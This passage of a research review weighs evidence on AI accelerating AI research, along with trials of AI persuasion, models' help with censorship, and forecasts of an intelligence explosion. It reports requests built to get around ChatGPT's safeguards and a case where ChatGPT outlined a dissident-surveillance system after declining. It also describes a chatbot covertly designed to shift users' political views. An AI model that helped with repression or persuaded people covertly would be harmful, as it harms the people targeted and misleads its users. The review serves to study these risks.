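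METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to distrust 1.4. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, so any comparison with that period makes its later progress look faster.

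The benchmarks are therefore good evidence of some acceleration but only moderate evidence of a doubling. METR based its figure of two partly on other evidence, most of which is not public.

### How much of it was AI

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this estimate implies that it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

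The interviews suggest that AI helps by making more experiments practical. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so the 80 percent figure is METR's own judgement.

Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

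Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a list of what sped up its research would help a competitor. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But they cover the parts of the argument that most need checking. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the benchmark analysis is public but the reasons for crediting AI with the speedup are not. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

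### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI automation could plausibly be the cause.

The threshold is set relative to the fastest earlier rate, so a baseline that includes a slow period makes it look easier to reach than it is. The wording "observes or expects" does make it easier to reach, because Anthropic can meet the threshold before any doubling has happened.

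METR had already criticised Anthropic's account of this risk in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially long before automating all of it.

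By August people were arguing about that kind of partial acceleration. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

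In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a policy with a threshold of 2 leaves the company a lot of discretion.

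In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, made by people who have seen the redacted evidence.

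### Eight times as much code

Companies also publish their own indicators. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark report that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

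The most dramatic indicator is the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, for example, 90 percent of the compute was still going to other things. The figure also measures compute use, and a company can use a hundred times as much compute on something without getting a hundred times as much from it.

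Favaro and Clark say that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Coding is also only part of the job. If coding takes up five days of a ten-day project and becomes eight times faster, the project takes a little over five and a half days, making it about 1.8 times faster overall. Even instant coding could only double the speed. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, already affects Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

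The figure of 1.8 applies if people do the same mix of work as before but code faster. In that case, Anthropic's code output would also have risen only 1.8-fold. It rose eightfold, so unless the rest of the job has sped up too, staff must be writing much more code for each idea or design than before.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses this change to estimate uplift, which is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. The elasticity of substitution between code and other work is unknown. These are the model's results for three values of it.

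| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17 percent | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50 percent | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83 percent | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes across the rows. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so only an enormous speed-up could produce eight times as much code, and the hours they save go into their other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Anthropic could show which row is most accurate by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

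The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic is 1.8, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the middle row gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6.

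Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Two quarters later it was 8 times the old level. This argument is good against wordiness but weaker against low-value code, because people write more code that hardly matters when it is easier to write. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

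### Asking people how much AI helps

The fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll depends on people imagining a month of work without AI, which they are bad at doing. In an early 2025 study, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked some questions about speed, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and others about value, meaning how much more useful work people delivered. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

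Suppose a researcher spends four hours on experiments, at the same speed as before AI, and four hours using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the day's output would have taken 44 hours instead of 8, so the researcher can truthfully report working 5.5 times as fast. But if nobody would have bothered to build the dashboards before AI, the gain in value could be close to nothing.

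METR found other reasons to think the answers were too high. It looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing the earlier research may have made them more realistic, or too cautious.

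The sample was also far from random. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI tools may have been more willing to answer. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and question managers, who may judge more realistically than the people doing the work.

Respondents put the value of AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. A constant exaggeration would distort the levels more than the trend, so the rise is probably real. Anthropic staff also reported a rise. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they put their average speed-up at about 12 times in October, compared with 4 times in March. But staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

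### From faster researchers to faster progress

If staff are 12 times faster but the models are improving only twice as fast, most of the apparent gain in staff speed is not translating into faster model improvement. Cotra explains how both figures could be right.

AI progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. For total progress to double without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times once Cotra allows for uncertainty about the starting figures. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that doubling total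 progress would take about ten times as much labour.

That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement doesn't strongly support either number, because each step involves a guess and the polls asked a question people are known to answer badly.

The same steps in reverse show that the eightfold rise in code would imply little by itself. Taking the square root of Kwa's 2.5 times uplift gives about 1.6 times faster progress in algorithms. If algorithms account for half to two-thirds of progress, total progress is only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster. These figures are for the spring of 2026, and AI's help has probably grown since. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside forum post from just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 times, lower than Kwa's 2.5 but up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

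So the public indicators don't account for a doubling. Either AI's contribution rose steeply between spring and autumn, or AI helps with much more than coding, or the doubling is partly due to something else. METR's redacted evidence may show which explanation is right, and Anthropic could publish some of it once competitors have found the same methods.

### A speed-up that has happened and one that would continue

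In the Jones model, a single improvement in research tools could double a year's progress, so one such year does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose that research effort normally triples every year, and that returns to research and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, are both 1. Algorithmic efficiency then also triples every year. Now suppose that AI multiplies research effort by four on one day, and that the multiplier stays at four from then on.

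| Year after the change | Gain in efficiency that year | Pace relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.7-fold | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.2-fold | 1.05 |

The company makes two years of progress in the first year. After that, it uses up ideas faster than before, but its research effort grows no faster than it used to, so the pace falls almost back to normal. To keep the ninefold pace, AI's contribution would have to triple every year, on top of the usual growth in staff and compute.

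METR's main finding fits both the first row of this table and the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. The next year of AECI scores will help distinguish these explanations. If the pace falls back while AI remains as useful as it is now, the speed-up was a single step. If the pace stays at double, AI's contribution is still growing. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to rise further even after subtracting the effects of new staff and chips, so Anthropic would have to publish those figures along with the scores.

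METR looked for anything that would stop the acceleration over the next year and found no obvious bottleneck in compute or data. This finding is important evidence against the fading pattern in the table, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

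A more direct test would compare one model with the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to rise by more than about 15 percent for each point on the capabilities index. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had an unreleased model in August that scored 1.5 points above its comparison model on the AECI. If the two indexes use similar units, switching research teams to that model would have to raise their productivity by about 23 percent to reach that threshold. The company could give the new model to some teams a month before others and compare what they finished, though the difference would be harder to measure if the teams shared ideas.

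The same unreleased model shows why a general index may miss the most relevant changes. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised the unreleased model for internal work, which would make its gains narrow.

Some of Anthropic's existing tests would also be more informative with a small change. In one, each new model gets a program for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But every model starts from the same slow program, so each can make the same easy improvements again, which real researchers cannot do. Starting each model from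 the best version its predecessor produced would show whether models are improving faster than improvements are getting harder to find.

It also matters how quickly the work that only people can do is shrinking. Judgement about what to try next is the hardest part of that work to measure. Favaro and Clark describe a test built from 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or a model had proposed the better next step. It preferred the best model's proposal 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

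Anthropic chose these moments because the person had done badly. On another 127 moments, where the person's decision was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Their judgement was improving but still well below a researcher's on a good day. If the 20 percent figure rises steadily from one model to the next, people will be losing the part of the work they have so far been needed for.

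## Controlled experiments on research, persuasion and obedience

Anthropic was hiring people and buying chips while its staff adopted AI tools, so its records can't show exactly how much AI contributed. Researchers can answer a narrower question more cleanly by randomly choosing who gets to use AI, or for which tasks, because this evens out other differences between the groups on average.

### Developers with and without AI

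The best-known trial of this kind tested AI tools that are now outdated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they had known for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, they randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

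In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 people | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same people | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
| Second trial, 47 new people | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |

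METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI would save one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, for a total of 31 of the 100 hours. If the developer leaves the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 10 percent instead of 31 percent.

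Some of this may also have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The trial's estimate of a 19 percent slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic, even for early 2025.

The obvious fixes to METR's experiment have drawbacks. METR could have some developers work entirely without AI, instead of barring AI only on certain tasks, but then even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to join. It could give everyone the same tasks, but those would be less like the developers' real work. A company could order some of its teams to work without AI for a month, but it would lose a month of their best work.

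### What agents gain for each dollar

Developer trials measure how much AI helps a person. To measure how well AI agents work alone, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cover chips and the models' running costs, and asked them to improve on a record from March 2026.

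METR then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to get more improvement for the money than the agent does. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR re-ran their solutions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up from the two best models, because some changes worked only for this exact target.

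METR estimated that each 1 percent gain costs $2,500 when people do the work, so people would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000. Running the agent several times at $1,000 per run would not necessarily match that gain, since each run may find the same easy improvements.

METR did not test people in this experiment. It estimated the human side of the comparison from interviews with two prolific contestants and an AI model's guesses about how long each past improvement took. If a 1 percent improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR's agents also wasted a lot of chip time. The finding that gains levelled off is more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

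AI did much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests the ability to choose and interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research tasks and recruited 24 human experts. Each expert or model designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, within 40 hours of computing on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with that computing time as the best expert on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

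The two results are compatible. People had been improving NanoGPT for almost two years, while nobody had worked on the new tasks, so those still had plenty of easy gains left. *TasteVal* also gives every participant a quick and reliable score, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

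The rate of progress on *TasteVal* depends on the measure. The leading models' computing efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no idea with any part that was new to the literature. They found none among the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention, and the result is weak evidence about whether models are capable of it.

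### The missing experiment on researchers and chips

None of these experiments settles whether a huge supply of AI researchers could make progress on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think economists have learned most of what they can about this question from existing data. They estimate that OpenAI's returns to research are slightly below 1. If chips account for two-thirds of research input and researchers can only partly replace them (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the effective returns are a third of that.

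They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which an AI company would randomly vary the amount of research labour its teams get as well as their computing power. In September 2026 they still listed this among the data they would ideally like to have, and called it expensive. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

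The experiment would also have to change the inputs by a large amount. In the equation that Whitfill and Wu use, with equal weight on researchers and chips, doubling the researchers while holding chips fixed raises output by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, 41 percent if it is 1, and 46 percent if it is 2. A company could hardly measure research output well enough to tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, the difference would be much easier to see, because output at an elasticity of 2 would be more than double the output at 0.5. No company can hire ten times the staff for a trial, but it could run ten times as many AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute. They also suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

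Researchers have run small versions of parts of the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the chip time fixed and varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 thought. More thinking made it more efficient, and a version that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version at its highest setting. That ratio implies that extra thought replaced about a quarter of the chip time, but the ratio's confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may have replaced none.

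*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports the opposite test, in which the same research agent got much faster chips. Its papers did not improve, and their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. This suggests that poor experimental design was holding the agent back. A better researcher might have used the extra computing power effectively.

Both tests are tiny by the standards of an AI company, while the supposed bottleneck is in large experiments. Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether methods found at small scale still work at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. It found that the most important advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and confirm, which counts against an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of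 chips. Testing this properly at the frontier would take a training run that only a few companies can afford.

### Persuasion in one conversation

Trials of persuasion are larger and cleaner, because a conversation takes minutes and researchers can measure opinions before and after it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned members of the British public to discuss a policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

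| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

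In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers normally work face to face, so having to type may have removed their main advantage.

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

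In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of such persuasive power outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

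### Persuasion over eight weeks

One reason may be that few people choose to argue about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. The chatbot behaved normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal version and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

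The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval that includes zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise three-question index, the covert effect was barely detectable and a tenth the size of the open one.

Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the subject mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. Still, 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to mention the subject were no more persuaded. The mentions were made in passing, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, which is much weaker than a sustained argument.

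Timing probably also explains some of the difference between the open and covert effects. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about three times the average. This was still well below the open conversation's effect, and these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

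People in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it detectably less during the trial. A company that pushed users harder would risk losing them.

### When the state also controls the rival sources

A government that licenses every chatbot in the country has less to fear from dissatisfied users, because they can't switch to an uncensored one. It also doesn't need to persuade people covertly. If an open conversation moves opinion by 21 points, getting one citizen in 20 to have one would match the effect of the whole covert campaign. The government could include these conversations in school lessons or compulsory training at work.

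A side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some idea of what might happen. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, and instructed it to present social media favourably to half of them. Opinions shifted by about half as much as in the open conversation on basic income, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

Control over rival sources could also keep people believing false claims for longer. Listeners in the British experiments were poor at spotting false claims, so correcting them depends on someone else being free to object. Persuasion faded over several months, perhaps partly because of what people heard afterwards, which a censor can change.

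On the other hand, people in these trials had little reason to distrust the chatbot. Citizens who know that the government controls a chatbot may discount its claims, or give the approved answer without believing it. No experiment has tested this in a country where the state also controls the alternatives. The 1-point result is therefore much more reassuring about covert persuasion by companies in a competitive market than about persuasion by a state monopoly.

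### Whether models help with repression

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how models reproduce the Chinese state's distinction between criticism, which it often permits, and calls for collective action, which it suppresses. In one test, four Chinese models had to label Chinese-language political messages as one or the other. The three that never refused correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the criticism and 99.8 percent of the calls to action.

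This task is close to a censor's job, and three of the four models did it accurately and without objection, as the model of replaced cooperation predicts. The fourth, Doubao, refused 14 percent of the time, almost always when the message called for action in China. At a 4.8 percent error rate, a platform with a million critical posts would still wrongly flag 48,000, and real posts are probably harder to classify than test items.

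The same Chinese models also refuse to help with criticism that the state permits, even though most of them can evidently distinguish it from criticism that the state forbids. A ruler who relied on such broad filters would miss some of the complaints that show where people are unhappy.

American models are not a dependable obstacle either. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which ChatGPT complied with 44 percent of requests for help with disinformation and censorship, the lowest rate of any category tested. This category had only 18 requests, so the true rate could be from about 25 to 66 percent, and some of the requests were deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. In one case ChatGPT declined to help suppress dissidents but then outlined how a system for doing so would combine cameras, phone records and social media. A general outline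 like this is much less useful to a police force than a working system.

Refusals can restrict political information, whether the developer meant to censor it or was only being cautious. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on controversial and previously censored political content. China's DeepSeek R1 and the American Llama 3.1 both refused material with hardly any harmful intent, and this pattern held whichever country was mentioned.

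### Leaders, languages and countries of origin

Researchers have also asked whether models favour authoritarian leaders. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared models' moral assessments of political figures. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably, while American models answering in English rated Hong Kong's opposition more favourably. Because the models differed in both language and country of origin, this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found no significant tendency for models to favour leaders from their own country.

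The language of a prompt seems to affect the political slant of a model's answers more consistently than the model's country of origin does, at least for China. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models, both Chinese and American, gave more pro-China answers about US–China disputes in Mandarin than in English. Switching from English to Portuguese had about a seventh of the effect, so most of the shift comes from something specific to Mandarin, probably the Chinese text the models were trained on.

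Two studies complicate this finding. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) compared how four models judged pairs of countries and found that they rarely changed which country they favored when the language changed. This and the earlier finding could both be right if language shifts a model's position slightly, since a graded score would show a small shift but a choice between two countries usually would not. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Chinese and English. Fifteen gave different results in the two languages, but the Chinese models did worse in English. DeepSeek passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, which the paper interprets as a sign of deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. That interpretation is a guess, because the test had only ten questions and the other two Chinese models the paper highlights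 differed by one answer between languages.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) finds that a model's apparent political leaning depends on whether researchers test it with abstract questionnaires or concrete policy decisions. It also cites a finding that Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19 percent of those asked in English. For Russian speakers, that gap probably mattered more than any opinion Bard might have expressed.

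Researchers would get better evidence on authoritarian bias by testing models on tasks an authoritarian government would give them, such as sorting messages or identifying organisers, especially if the same models also got equivalent tasks for the opposition.

### What trials miss

A trial changes conditions for a few people while the rest of society stays the same. If one party used persuasive AI, its opponents would too, and the effects might partly cancel out. None of these experiments exposed people to AI on both sides of an argument. A trial in research can show that a developer finishes a task sooner, but not whether the project is then held up waiting for a colleague's review or for chips.

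Opponents also adapt. Users who learn that a chatbot is biased may stop trusting it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect changes in a chatbot's politics by regularly asking it the same questions. Protesters could learn to write messages that a model labels as harmless criticism. The labelling test used fixed messages, so it measured accuracy only for people who aren't trying to evade the censor.

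Testing old models is a bigger problem in trials of research than in trials of persuasion. If the efficiency measured by *TasteVal* kept doubling every three months, a study that took a year to publish would describe models one sixteenth as efficient as current ones. In the covert persuasion trial, the main difficulty was getting people to discuss the subject at all. A change in habits, such as more people asking chatbots how to vote, would help with that more than a more capable model would.

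## Expert forecasts and why they disagree

Forecasters estimating the probability of an intelligence explosion have to combine models, past trends, company data and experiments, even when these conflict. They have published dates ranging from 2027 to 2040, but many of those dates are for different events.

### The forecasts side by side

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The specialists gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029, compared with 8 percent for the superforecasters.

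Individuals have since published higher estimates. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. Clark argues that most AI research is routine engineering, which AI can increasingly do. For example, the best AI score on a test of reproducing published research rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On a test of adapting small language models to new tasks, AI still scored only 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for human researchers.

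Clark thought AI could not yet invent radical ideas. In Clark's view, nothing had surpassed a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo made ten years earlier, and this was a mild reason for doubt. An AI system has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This is good evidence that AI can invent in mathematics, though mathematicians chose the problem.

Progress in mathematics also helped change the mind of podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

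Two of Patel's interviews include numerical forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will come before 2029. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-year forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds to the latest dates forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo.

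| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in METR's pilot, 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast | 2029 | 20 percent (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same pilot | The same | 2029 | 8 percent (median) |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its successor without people | End of 2028 | At least 60 percent |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human experts in every field | 2030 | Expected, no number |
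| Christiano, November 2026 | AI is powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | Within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | End of 2027 | "Likely" |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50 percent |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent |
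| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50 percent |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | Before 2029 | About 20 percent |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 50 percent (median) |

The pilot study's forecasts now look low. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic was already about twofold, with more than two years left in the forecast period, though it covers only one company and well-specified tasks.

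Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that developments the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

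Bringing every forecast forward by the size of the last error would be risky, because it assumes that whatever surprised people will keep surprising them. Superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

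### How the AI 2027 authors moved their dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, April 2025) is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors regularly update their forecasts of when there will be an "automated coder", an AI good enough at writing code that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows two authors' median dates from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

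| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Over eight months, both medians moved about two years earlier. Some of the April change came from new time-horizon data, which led Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also made a judgement after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He had required an automated coder to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year. At a steady four-month doubling time, that decision brings the date forward by about six months.

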